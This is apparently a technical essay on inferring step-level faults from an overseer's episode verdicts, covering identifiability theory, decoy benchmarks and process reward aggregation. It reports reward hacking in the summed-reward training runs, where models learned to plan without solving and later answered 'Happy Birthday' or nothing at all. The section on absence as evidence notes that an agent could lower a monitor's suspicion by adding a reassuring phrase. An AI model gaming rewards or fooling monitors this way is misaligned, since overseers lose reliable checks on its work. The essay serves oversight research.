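Some rules fail M-unambiguity only because of the worst case. An overseer who wants one to three clarifying questions in a ten-step episode rejects both an episode with no questions and one made up entirely of questions, so the rule isn't M-unambiguous. But swapping the labels turns an approved episode with two questions into one with eight, which the overseer would reject, so a single approved episode rules out the swap.

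He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, criticize Wang and colleagues' theory for relying on bags whose instances all share one label, which often can't occur in practice. They consider a model that has already grouped instances by label and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. Each training bag constrains this assignment, and the labels are learnable if and only if exactly one assignment satisfies all the constraints. If several do, the expected error with unlimited data is at most the share of groups whose labels differ between those assignments.

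By this standard, the rule about clarifying questions is learnable once the data include an approved episode, but the examiner's rule remains unlearnable. The assumption about groups is strong, though. He and Li note that pre-training can make a network more likely to form such groups, and that without such a restriction, a flexible enough model can fit the bag labels while getting hidden labels wrong.

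Wang and colleagues assume that the instances in a bag are independent, which is also a strong assumption for the steps of an episode. Suppose an agent apologizes after every mistake and at no other time. Under the any-positive rule, a model that marks only the apologies as faulty predicts every verdict correctly. If the steps were independent, some episodes would contain an apology but no mistake, and the overseer would approve them, contradicting the model. Jia and colleagues' guarantee allows dependent steps, but it requires every sound prefix to also appear in some correct solution, which excludes this case.

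### From verdict error to step error

M-unambiguity guarantees that the step error goes to zero as the verdict error does, but the decrease may be very slow. For ten steps and a verdict error of 0.001, the tenth root of the verdict error is about 0.50. With the constants included, the bound on the step error is 0.94, which guarantees almost nothing.

The bound is this weak because a model can misjudge many steps and still get almost every verdict right. Suppose half of all steps are faulty and each verdict applies the any-positive rule to ten steps. A model that calls every step faulty is wrong about half of the steps, but its verdict is wrong only if all ten steps are sound, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A model that swaps the two labels is wrong about every step, but its verdict is wrong only if all ten are sound or all ten are faulty, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

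M-unambiguous rules avoid this problem if they also meet a second condition, 1-unambiguity, which requires at least one position in the bag where changing the label changes the verdict, whatever the other labels are. An overseer who reports the number of faulty steps meets this condition, because changing any one label changes the count by one. The any-positive rule fails it, because changing one label doesn't change the verdict if another step is faulty.

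If a rule is both 1-unambiguous and M-unambiguous, the step error is at most of the same order as the verdict error once the latter is small enough. The proof looks at bags with a single mistake in the sensitive position and correct labels everywhere else. These have a probability of at least

s × (1 − s)^(M − 1),

and the model gets the verdict wrong on all of them. When s is small, this is close to s itself. For a reported count, every position is sensitive, so a verdict error of 0.001 in ten-step episodes implies a step error of only about 0.0001.

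Wang and colleagues also prove a version between these two. Suppose there are I positions such that, whenever they all have the same label, changing all of them to another label changes the verdict, regardless of the remaining positions. For a rule that is also M-unambiguous, the step error is then at most of the order of the I-th root of the verdict error. For an overseer who rejects episodes with at least r faulty steps out of M, changing I steps from sound to faulty has to bring rejection even if all the others are sound, so I must be at least r. Changing them back has to bring approval even if all the others are faulty, so I must also be at least M − r + 1. The smallest possible I is the larger of these two numbers:

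| What the overseer of a ten-step episode does | Root of the verdict error | Value at a verdict error of 0.001, constants aside |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects if at least one step is faulty | 10th | 0.50 |
| Rejects if at least three are faulty | 8th | 0.42 |
| Rejects if at least six are faulty (a majority) | 6th | 0.32 |
| Reports the number of faulty steps | 1st | 0.001 |
| Approves if three to seven are faulty | none | no guarantee |

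Among the yes/no thresholds, the strictest and the most lenient have the weakest guarantees, and those near the middle have the strongest.

The difference also affects how much data the guarantees require. With M-unambiguity alone, the number of bags the theorem requires grows with c^(2M − 2)/ε^M, where c is the number of labels and ε is the target step error. For ten steps (M = 10), two labels and a target error of 0.1, this factor is about 2.6 × 10¹⁵. With both conditions, the factor is 1/ε for small enough ε.

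### Common faults and rare ones

These guarantees are for worst-case data, and many real data sets are easier. If only one step in twenty is faulty, about 60 percent of ten-step episodes are entirely sound. A model that labels every step faulty then gets 60 percent of verdicts wrong instead of one in a thousand, so training would quickly correct it.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2024), in *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*, account for label frequencies. For pairs of instances, they calculate the largest error a model could make on each label, given the model's verdict error. These bounds don't require M-unambiguity, and they limit the overall error more tightly than the earlier theory. In their main example, the learner sees two handwritten digits and is told only their maximum. If all ten digits are equally common, 0 is the hardest to learn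 and 9 the easiest. A pair has a maximum of 0 only when both digits are 0, which happens once in a hundred pairs. If the data instead contain every maximum equally often, 0 becomes the easiest.

If sound steps are labeled 0 and faulty steps 1, taking the maximum of the step labels is the same as applying the any-positive rule. The same reasoning therefore explains why sound steps are hard to learn when few episodes are entirely sound, as in the example where half of all steps are faulty.

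The 2024 paper also estimates how frequent each hidden label is from the bag labels alone. Suppose an overseer who follows the any-positive rule approves 60 percent of ten-step episodes. If the steps are independent, the share of sound steps is the tenth root of 0.60, or about 0.95, so about 5 percent of steps are faulty. A model that marks many more steps as faulty must be mislabeling some of them. Methods that use these estimates during or after training improved accuracy by up to 14 percent over strong alternatives. But they don't help with the examiner's rule, because the same share of exams is approved whether 30 or 70 percent of questions are hard.

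### A rule that is sensitive but still ambiguous

A rule can give a different verdict whenever one label changes and still not determine the labels. Suppose a ten-step episode is positive if an odd number of its steps are faulty. Changing any one label changes the verdict, so the rule is 1-unambiguous. But flipping all ten labels turns k faulty steps into 10 − k, which is odd whenever k is odd, so the verdict stays the same.

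Upreti and Belle (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Weak Supervision*, observed a failure of this kind in training. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from 2,000 pairs. The only supervision for each pair was a set of three possible results of an operation on the two digits, one of them correct. The operations were addition, multiplication and bitwise XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The XOR of 2 (010) and 7 (111) is 5 (101).

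| Operation | 1-unambiguous | M-unambiguous | Pairs whose predicted digits gave the right result | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | yes | yes | 96% | 98% |
| Multiplication | no | yes | 96% | 98% |
| XOR | yes | no | 96% | 44% |

The average for XOR combines two very different outcomes. In about half of the 20 runs, the network recognized more than 90 percent of the digits, and in the others it recognized almost none. In the failed runs, it probably exchanged 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. This flips the last binary digit of both numbers, which leaves their XOR unchanged. For example, 2 and 7 become 3 and 6, and both pairs give 5. Upreti and Belle didn't check whether each failed run had learned this exchange. Accuracy on pairs was no lower in the failed runs, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

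### When the rule is also unknown

An overseer's rule is rarely known in advance. Wang and colleagues also consider a learner that has a set of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and chooses a rule and a model together. Choosing the rule gives the learner another way to explain the verdicts while labeling the steps wrongly.

Suppose the overseer rejects an episode if any step is faulty. A learner could swap the two labels and conclude that the overseer rejects an episode unless all its steps are "faulty". For an episode with two sound steps and one faulty step, the learner sees two "faulty" steps and one "sound" step, so it predicts rejection, which is correct. For three sound steps it sees three "faulty" ones and correctly predicts approval. In symbols, if y is 1 for a faulty step and 0 for a sound one,

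max(y₁, …, yₘ) = 1 − min(1 − y₁, …, 1 − yₘ), with m steps in the episode.

The left side is the "any step is positive" rule, and the right side is the "not all steps are positive" rule applied to the swapped labels. They agree on every episode, so no verdict can distinguish them. Every other rule for yes/no labels also has an equivalent rule for the swapped labels. For ten steps, "at least three faulty" becomes "at most seven faulty".

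To learn the labels in this setting, Wang and colleagues need a condition on the candidate rules and an assumption about the models. The condition applies when all the instances in a bag have the same label, but a model mistakes some of them for a second label. No candidate rule may then give the correct verdict for every mixture of the two labels that could result. For yes/no labels and verdicts, this excludes only rules that give every bag the same verdict.

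The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that every model the learner might choose correctly labels at least a fixed share q of the instances of each label. The step error is then again at most of the order of the M-th root of the verdict error, multiplied by 1/q. The assumption excludes a model that swaps the labels, because such a model is never right. The assumption would even make the examiner's three-to-seven rule learnable. But a neural network that can represent the correct labels can usually represent the swapped ones too, so the learner needs some other way to rule them out.

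A few labeled steps can help distinguish a model from its mirror image, which gives every step the opposite label. If the better model labels 90 percent of steps correctly, a single labeled step identifies it 90 percent of the time. A majority vote over three independently chosen steps identifies it 97 percent of the time. For a related assumption, Wang and colleagues suggest adding a small labeled set to the training loss, with a large weight to rule out models that do badly on it.

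Knowing the direction of the rule also helps. Suppose the learner knows that the overseer rejects episodes with at least r faulty steps, but doesn't know r. The mirror image of such a rule rejects episodes with few faulty steps, so it isn't among the candidates. The argument for a known rule still works without the extra assumption, because a model that labels every step of an entirely sound episode as faulty gets the verdict wrong for every possible r.

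Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that with more than two labels, the labels can remain undetermined even when exchanging any two of them would violate the data. For example, suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2, and the verdict on three instances is the remainder when the sum of their labels is divided by 3. Exchanging any two labels changes some verdicts, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 changes none, because it changes the sum by a multiple of 3.

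Direct labels can also resolve these cases. In another of Takemura and colleagues' examples, four groups of images each show a different digit from 0 to 3, and the learner knows only that the first and fourth digits add up to 3, and that the second and third do too. Eight assignments of digits to groups fit these sums, but labeling the first and second groups leaves only one. In favorable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of assignments that fit.

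A learned rule can also fit all the training data but fail on new combinations. In an example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a model must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. Labeling even digits 0 and odd digits 1, then subtracting the second label from the first, gives the right answer for all of these pairs. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a learner can identify both the labels and the rule. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

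### Weighted sums of digits

Wang and colleagues tested learning with an unknown rule on bags of two, three or four handwritten digits. Each bag's label was a weighted sum of its digits, and the learner had to work out both the digits and the weights, which were usually whole numbers from 1 to 5. The researchers compared several systems that combine neural networks with logical rules.

With two digits per bag and 4,000 bags, the four best systems recognized 96 to 98 percent of digits without any labeled digits. Ordinary training on 4,000 labeled digits reached 93 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because 4,000 bags contain 8,000 digits, and ordinary training on 8,000 labeled digits reached 96 percent. Two other systems reached only 9 and 40 percent, although they had 10,000 bags.

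Larger bags were harder, partly because four digits can have 10,000 combinations of labels. NeuroLog, one of the systems, adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that give the right sum. Scallop keeps only the few most probable ones, which makes it faster. The researchers also tried training the digit recognizer on 16 labeled digits first, which gave it 58 percent accuracy before it was trained on any bags.

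| Digits per bag | Number of bags | System | No labeled digits | 16 labeled digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | NeuroLog | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 4,000 | NeuroLog | 61% | 97% |
| 3 | 4,000 | Scallop, 4 combinations | 53% | 97% |
| 4 | 10,000 | Scallop, 1 combination | 36% | 54% |
| 4 | 10,000 | Scallop, 4 combinations | 51% | 78% |

For bags of three, 16 labels turned a poor model into a very good one. For bags of four, Scallop with one combination finished slightly below the 58 percent it started with. When the researchers supplied the weights, accuracy was above 98 percent even for bags of ten, so much of the difficulty came from not knowing the rule.

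The choice of rules partly explains the success without any labels. Reversing the digits, so that 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8, would require negative weights and an added constant, and the candidate rules allowed neither. A weighted sum also gives much more information than a yes or no. For two digits it can take dozens of values, and a sum of zero means that every digit in the bag is 0.

Upreti and Belle also had their system choose between operations. With a trained digit recognizer, it picked the correct operation in every run. But they had trained the recognizer using that operation, so the test shows only that the system can identify a rule that the recognizer's labels already fit. The system also identified XOR every time, though XOR training often produces a recognizer that gets almost every digit wrong.

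## What happens when the assumed rule is wrong

Suppose an agent's episodes have ten steps, each faulty with probability 0.1 independently of the others. The overseer rejects an episode only if it has two or more faults, but the learner assumes the any-positive rule, under which one fault is enough for rejection. About 35 percent of episodes have no faults, 39 percent have one and 26 percent have at least two, so the overseer accepts 74 percent of episodes, and 53 percent of those contain a fault. Under the any-positive rule, every step in an accepted episode is sound, so the learner labels the faulty step in each of these episodes as sound. Episodes have one faulty step on average, so the learner mislabels 39 percent of all faulty steps.

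The verdicts may not reveal the mistake. Suppose the learner's model can tell faulty steps from sound ones perfectly and combines its probabilities with the noisy-OR. The model then fits the verdicts best when it gives each faulty step a fault probability of about 0.34. An episode with one fault scores 0.34, and an episode with two scores 1 − 0.66², or 0.56. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model predicts every verdict correctly but rates every faulty step as more likely sound than faulty.

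With the maximum instead of the noisy-OR, the best-fitting probability is 0.41, and an episode scores 0.41 however many faults it has. The model therefore accepts every episode and gets 26 percent of the verdicts wrong, which makes the error much easier to notice.

### Copying the verdict to every step

Now suppose that one fault is enough for rejection, but the learner copies the verdict to every step, as the wrapper for the collective rule does. The learner then labels a sound step "faulty" whenever at least one of the other nine steps is faulty. This has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁹, so the learner mislabels 61 percent of sound steps.

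The order of the steps from safest to riskiest can survive this. If a kind of step is faulty with probability q, and the other steps in its episodes are no better or worse than usual, the share of its copied labels that are "faulty" is

q + (1 − q) × 0.61.

The score is 0.61 for a step that is never faulty, 0.81 for one that is faulty half the time and 0.96 for one that is faulty nine times out of ten. A team could use these scores as they are to find the riskiest step in an episode, but if it stopped the agent whenever the score exceeded 0.5, it would stop the agent at every step.

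Even the order can be wrong. A harmless step, like the apologies in the previous section, may appear only in episodes with real faults, and all its copied labels are then "faulty".

### Three tests with a misleading signal

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, checked whether popular methods follow the any-positive rule when the training data also permit another explanation. They built three artificial data sets, each testing one property of a method, like unit tests in software.

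In the standard test, each instance has 16 features. Most instances are background, with features centered on 0. Positive bags also contain one to four positive instances, whose features are either centered on 1 or more widely spread. Every negative training bag contains a decoy, an instance with all its features close to −10, and no positive training bag does. A model can therefore fit the training labels by looking for positive instances or by looking for the decoy, which is easier to detect, and calling a bag positive when it has none.

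The decoy switches classes in the test bags, appearing in every positive bag and no negative bag. A model that detects positive instances is unaffected, but one that uses the decoy's absence to identify positive bags gets the labels backward.

Raff and Holt measure performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive bag above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A method fails if its AUC is above 0.5 on the training bags and below 0.5 on the test bags, because the signal it learned in training tends to rank negative test bags above positive ones.

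The second test uses the same decoy but requires two kinds of instance, one with features close to 2 and the other with features close to 3. A positive bag contains one to four instances of each, and a negative bag contains a single instance of one of them. Raff and Holt call this a threshold test, but it only requires at least one instance of each kind, so it is also a presence rule.

The third test has no decoy and checks whether a model counts relevant instances instead of detecting whether both required kinds are present. The two kinds have features close to 2 and −2. A positive training bag has one or two instances of each kind, and a negative one has one or two instances of a single kind. A model could therefore call a bag positive if it has at least three relevant instances, regardless of kind. If half the bags are positive, this shortcut labels 88 percent of the training bags correctly.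 Negative test bags contain 35 to 40 instances of a single kind, so the shortcut mislabels all of them as positive. If an overseer requires both a backup and a check, a learner using this shortcut would approve an episode with forty backups and no check.

Raff and Holt trained neural networks on 100,000 bags and older methods, based on support vector machines, on at most 1,000. These are the AUCs on the test bags:

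| Method | Standard test | Two required kinds | Variety or quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Graph network | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | 0.488 | 0.503 | 0.515 |
| mi-SVM | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.054 |
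| MI-SVM | 1.000 | 0.828 | 0.518 |
| Label copying (SIL) | 0.998 | 0.732 | 0.180 |
| MICA | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.481 |
| MissSVM | 0.551 | 0.763 | 0.093 |
| Set kernel (NSK) | 0.000 | 0.966 | 0.000 |
| Minimum–maximum kernel (STK) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

On the standard test, four popular networks (MI-Net, attention pooling, TransMIL and the graph network) had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0 on the test bags. They combine the instances into one description of the bag, then classify it with a layer that can use anything as evidence, including the absence of a decoy. The similarly named mi-Net passed. It scores each instance separately and keeps the maximum, so the absence of an instance can't raise a bag's score. CausalMIL, which infers a label for each instance and has the any-positive rule built in, also passed.

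The Hopfield network hardly learned the training data, with a training AUC of 0.495. Raff and Holt count it as a failure on the standard test, though that AUC doesn't meet their criterion for failure.

On the second test, mi-Net's AUC fell from 0.999 in training to 0 in testing. Failure is unsurprising, since a maximum over single instances can't check for two kinds at once. Raff and Holt attribute the result to overfitting. But some of the figures for this test look wrong. A true maximum over instance scores can't have a training AUC above about 0.84 on these bags, yet mi-Net's is listed as 0.999. MI-Net's test accuracy is listed as zero and its AUC as 0.827, but a model that gets every bag wrong must rank every negative bag above every positive one, so its AUC must be 0. The results of the standard test have no such contradictions.

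### Why passing certifies nothing

Failing one of these tests shows that a method can learn the wrong rule, but passing shows only that it avoided one particular wrong rule on one data set. The label-copying method is not designed to follow the any-positive rule, yet it easily passed the standard test. The positive kinds in that test occur only in positive bags, so copying always gives them the right label. The method failed the third test, where both required kinds also occur in negative bags.

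The criterion is also lenient enough that CausalMIL passed the second test with an AUC of 0.500, which is no better than guessing. Attention pooling got a perfect score on the second test but failed the other two. Because the any-positive rule is a special case of the threshold rules, Raff and Holt consider a method that fails the standard test invalid for threshold rules too, regardless of its other scores.

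### When absence is good evidence

The networks that failed the standard test had learned the rule "negative if and only if the bag contains a decoy", which fits every training label. This is an any-positive rule with the labels swapped. Raff and Holt call it wrong because they designed the data around the opposite rule and regard the rule's direction as part of the problem definition. This is reasonable in medicine, where a diagnosis of cancer should depend on finding cancer. A model that has learned to look for the absence of something unrelated may fail at a new hospital.

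Other verdicts do depend on absence. For example, an overseer may reject episodes that lack a backup. If rejection is the positive label, mi-Net can't represent this rule, but the networks that failed the standard test could learn it. Learning from absence is therefore an error only if the true verdict doesn't depend on absence.

The difference matters when someone is trying to fool the model. Raff and Holt mention attacks on malware detectors that add harmless content to a malicious file until the detector lets it through. If a monitor has learned to assign a higher suspicion score when a reassuring phrase is missing, an agent can lower its score by including the phrase. A monitor that takes the maximum over separately scored steps doesn't have this weakness, because an extra step can never lower the maximum.

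### Building the rule into the model

Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*, try to guarantee the any-positive rule through the structure of the model. They represent each instance as a long vector, chosen so that the vectors of different kinds are nearly at right angles. The model adds up the vectors in a bag to get a single vector s, then checks whether the bag contains a kind with vector c by calculating the dot product c · s. Each instance of that kind adds ‖c‖², the squared length of c, to the result, and instances of other kinds add roughly zero.

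Real data don't come as such vectors, so an encoder network learns to produce them, and a clustering step replaces each vector with the nearest one from a small set. Training then finds the concept vectors that indicate a positive bag.

The model had test AUCs of 0.987, 0.873 and 0.915 on Raff and Holt's three tests, with accuracies of 90, 82 and 88 percent. Dhrubo and colleagues note that no other method did clearly better than chance on all three.

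It is less clear which rule the model follows, because the paper describes three. The theoretical part takes the highest match over all concepts, so a bag is positive if any concept is present. The description of the full method finds the best match for each concept and then takes the minimum over concepts, so every concept must be present. The pseudocode finds the best concept for each instance and takes the minimum over instances, so every instance must match some concept. Suppose there are two concepts, and a bag contains one instance that matches the first and one background instance. This bag is positive only under the any-concept rule. Adding an instance of the second concept makes it positive under the all-concepts rule too, but the background instance still makes it negative under the pseudocode.

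The first two versions are the same when there is only one concept. The tuned number of concepts was one for both sets of musk molecules and between five and twenty for the six other standard data sets.

Enforcing a rule can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. On CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node images, the model was 81 percent accurate. CausalMIL reached 69 percent, and DSMIL, a network that doesn't enforce the any-positive rule, reached 87 percent. Dhrubo and colleagues argue that networks like DSMIL do better by using signals that shouldn't count. That is possible, but accuracy on similar images can't show whether they did.

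### Adding up the rewards for steps

A wrong rule can do more damage when an agent trains on it, because the agent learns to produce whatever the rule overvalues. In reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is usually the sum of its own reward and all later ones. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) instead tried the average, product, minimum and maximum of a solution's step scores as rewards for training language models. It included the maximum in case a solution needs only one decisively good step.

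Cheng and colleagues compare the sum with the minimum. In their minimum form, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's reward as its credit, and later steps get zero. Suppose a solution has four steps and the third is wrong:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the process reward model | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Credit under the sum | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
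| Credit under the minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the steps' credits are summed, even the wrong step has positive credit, and adding easy steps could raise the solution's total further. Summing would suit an overseer who lets good steps offset bad ones, but good steps don't make up for an error in a proof.

Existing training software adds up rewards, so Cheng and colleagues change the rewards instead of the software. They replace each reward rᵢ with

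rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / (exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)).

This resembles the softmax-weighted sum that Jia and colleagues use, but it gives the most weight to the lowest reward. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full reward and the other rewards drop to zero, so summing the new rewards gives the credits in the last row of the table. Cheng and colleagues use a temperature of 0.1, at which the wrong step in this example already has more than 99.9 percent of the weight.

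Researchers trained a process reward model on human step labels, then used it to train three language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed rewards, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. The reward model gave high scores to opening steps that planned the work. Summing the rewards made the model more likely to write these steps and less likely to write solution steps, some of which were wrong, so it learned to think about problems without solving them. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

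The minimum form didn't collapse in this way. These are the average scores at the best saved point in training, compared with training on automatic checks of the final answer:

| Language model | Before training | Answer checks | Step rewards (minimum) | Step rewards and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
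| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The combined version checked answers for a tenth of the problems. On one benchmark, the two versions with step rewards also needed about 30 percent as many training steps as answer checks alone to reach a given accuracy. The 53.3 average depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which the combined version scored 82.5 and the other two each scored 60. Without that set, the three averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are within a point of one another.

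With step rewards alone, the minimum form also led to reward hacking eventually, at about step 270. The language model began to answer problems with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it scores a polite opening before it can detect that no solution follows. The rule is also incomplete, because it accepts any episode without a faulty step, including an empty one. An overseer also wants an answer, and the occasional answer checks add this presence requirement.

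The choice of unit for assigning credit can also cause problems. In another variant, Cheng and colleagues compared each response with the average reward per step in other responses to the same problem. This penalized responses with many steps, and the model learned to write its whole answer as one step.

Answer checks also failed. In a run that doubled the step rewards, the checker began to accept long, repetitive responses because their final answers were right, and training collapsed within five updates. Changing the aggregation rule would not have stopped the checker from accepting those responses.

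### Choosing among candidate solutions

Even without further training, the rule affects which answer a user receives. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions to a problem and a process reward model picks the one with the highest score. The usual scores are the minimum of the step scores, their product, and the score of the last step. Each of these can pick a different solution:

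| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | six at 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.95, 0.65, 0.95 | 0.65 | **0.59** | 0.95 |
| Z | 0.95, 0.30, 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.28 | **0.99** |

Multiplying the step scores penalizes X for its length. Using only the last score favors Z despite its doubtful second step. That is a mistake if the 0.30 is the probability that the second step is correct, but not if it is the chance of still reaching the right answer from there, because the solution then recovered and the last score reflects the recovery.

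Models of the second type usually learn from Monte Carlo labels, which depend on how often a language model reaches the right answer from each step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* tested the three scores with N = 8. The last step's score worked significantly better than the minimum or product for reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for those trained on step labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found the same pattern.

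The advice doesn't always hold. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on Monte Carlo labels after reducing the errors in them. With the larger training set, selecting by the minimum score gave a correct answer 70.1 percent of the time, and selecting by the last step's score did so 68.9 percent of the time. With the smaller set, the figures were 69.1 and 69.3 percent. Reducing the errors may have made the labels more like judgments of single steps. These differences are small, but a reward model could add at most 7 points, since taking the most common answer scored 68.7 percent without one and perfect selection would have scored 75.7.

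Gadetsky and colleagues trained a reward model without step labels or answers. Using the last step's score and using the product of the step scores gave average results within about one point of each other. Gadetsky and colleagues use the last step, as does *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

Another option is the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n step scores, which removes the penalty for length. It gives 0.90 for X, 0.84 for Y and 0.66 for Z. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five scores for reasoning about images, including the share of correct steps and a score that rewards consecutive correct steps. The geometric mean was the best or close to the best throughout.

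Comparisons between reward models can confound the effect of training with the effect of the scoring rule. In the comparison described earlier, Jia and colleagues scored some models by the product and others by the minimum, so part of any difference between the two groups may come from the rule rather than the training.

### Right answers from flawed steps

Best-of-N tests count the chosen solution as correct if its final answer is right, even if its steps are wrong. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a manual check of a sample of correct-answer solutions, many of which contained errors, especially on harder problems. A reward model that correctly gives such a solution a low score can score worse on a best-of-N test as a result.

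Best-of-N results can therefore favor a reward model that is worse at finding errors. In best-of-N selection, a model trained on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels picked correct answers 65.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent for a model trained on 264,000 solutions with human step labels. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1 and the one trained on human labels scored 56.5.

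ProcessBench includes 259 solutions to Omni-MATH problems that have the right answer but at least one faulty step. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels found the errors in 1 percent of these solutions. One trained on human labels found them in 28 percent. The best 7-billion-parameter model found them in 56 percent. It was trained only on solutions for which Monte Carlo estimates and a language-model judge agreed on the location of the error.

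Monte Carlo labels are weak here because they too depend on final answers. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every step as sound when the final answer is correct, so errors in those solutions go undetected. The mismatch at the start of this section had the same effect, since the learner had to treat faults in accepted episodes as sound.

A formula can also look stricter than it is. In four published reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. Since that step usually contains the answer, taking the minimum over all steps often meant judging only the answer.

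### Checks on the overseer's rule

An overseer's team can test for these errors directly because, unlike the locksmith, it can ask for more verdicts. It can edit a single step and request a new verdict on the whole episode, without telling the reviewer what changed. It should also resubmit some unedited episodes to measure how often verdicts change without an edit.

Different edits expose different errors:

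- Repairing a suspect step in a rejected episode shows whether that step was decisive. If the overseer still rejects the episode, the step may nevertheless be faulty, since another fault may be enough for rejection.
- Adding harmless, irrelevant steps exposes a rule based on length or on an average.
- Removing a reassuring step, such as a message that all tests passed, shows whether its absence counts against the agent.
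- Moving a step without changing its effect exposes a preference for good endings.

The team can give the same edited episodes to the trained model. If deleting a reassuring message changes the model's prediction but not the overseer's verdict, the model has learned to rely on the message's absence, which the overseer ignores. Raff and Holt's decoy exposes this error.

Single edits can't separate every pair of rules. Suppose an episode has two faults and repairing either one wins approval. The overseer may reject any episode with two faults, or may object only to this combination. To find out, the team can vary the number of faults, planting known errors of similar severity in sound episodes. The lengths of the episodes should vary too, since otherwise a limit on the number of faults looks the same as a limit on their share:

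| Episode | Rejects at one fault | Rejects at two faults | Rejects if more than 15% of steps are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 1 fault | reject | accept | accept |
| 10 steps, 2 faults | reject | reject | reject |
| 20 steps, 2 faults | reject | reject | accept |

This check would expose the mistaken assumption in the first calculation, because the overseer would accept episodes with one planted fault. It covers only the kinds of fault the team thinks to plant.

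An easier check uses verdicts the team already has. The team trains one model for each candidate rule and compares their predictions on held-out episodes. It should compare the predicted probabilities as well as the share of correct verdicts. In the first calculation, the noisy-OR model predicted every verdict correctly at a cutoff of 0.5. But it gave a 34 percent chance of rejection to episodes that the overseer always accepts, and only a 56 percent chance to episodes with two faults, which the overseer always rejects. Its average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual verdict, is about 0.29. A model with the right rule could have a loss close to zero.

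Testing on held-out verdicts can't reveal a signal that misleads the model in the same way in the training and held-out episodes. Raff and Holt's four networks would have looked perfect on new bags with the decoy in its original place. Some of the held-out episodes should therefore involve a different agent or task, or differ in length. If the rule gives the same verdicts when the instance labels are swapped, no set of verdicts can distinguish a model from one with those labels swapped.

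Labeling a few steps can settle that question. It can also reveal inflated probabilities caused by copied verdicts, or a model that flags only the last step of a faulty episode. The most useful steps to label are often in accepted episodes. If the overseer rejects every episode that contains a fault, accepted episodes contain none, so a single clear fault in one is evidence against the rule. In the first calculation, 53 percent of accepted episodes contain a fault, so checking every step in five of them would find at least one fault 98 percent of the time, though rarer faults would need a larger sample.

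The labels should also cover several types of error. Ding and colleagues examined 60 faulty solutions and found that their reward model caught 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. A sample of mostly calculation errors would have made the model look more reliable than it is. The people who label the steps also have to apply the overseer's standards. Otherwise, a disagreement about what counts as a fault would look like evidence that the assumed rule is wrong.
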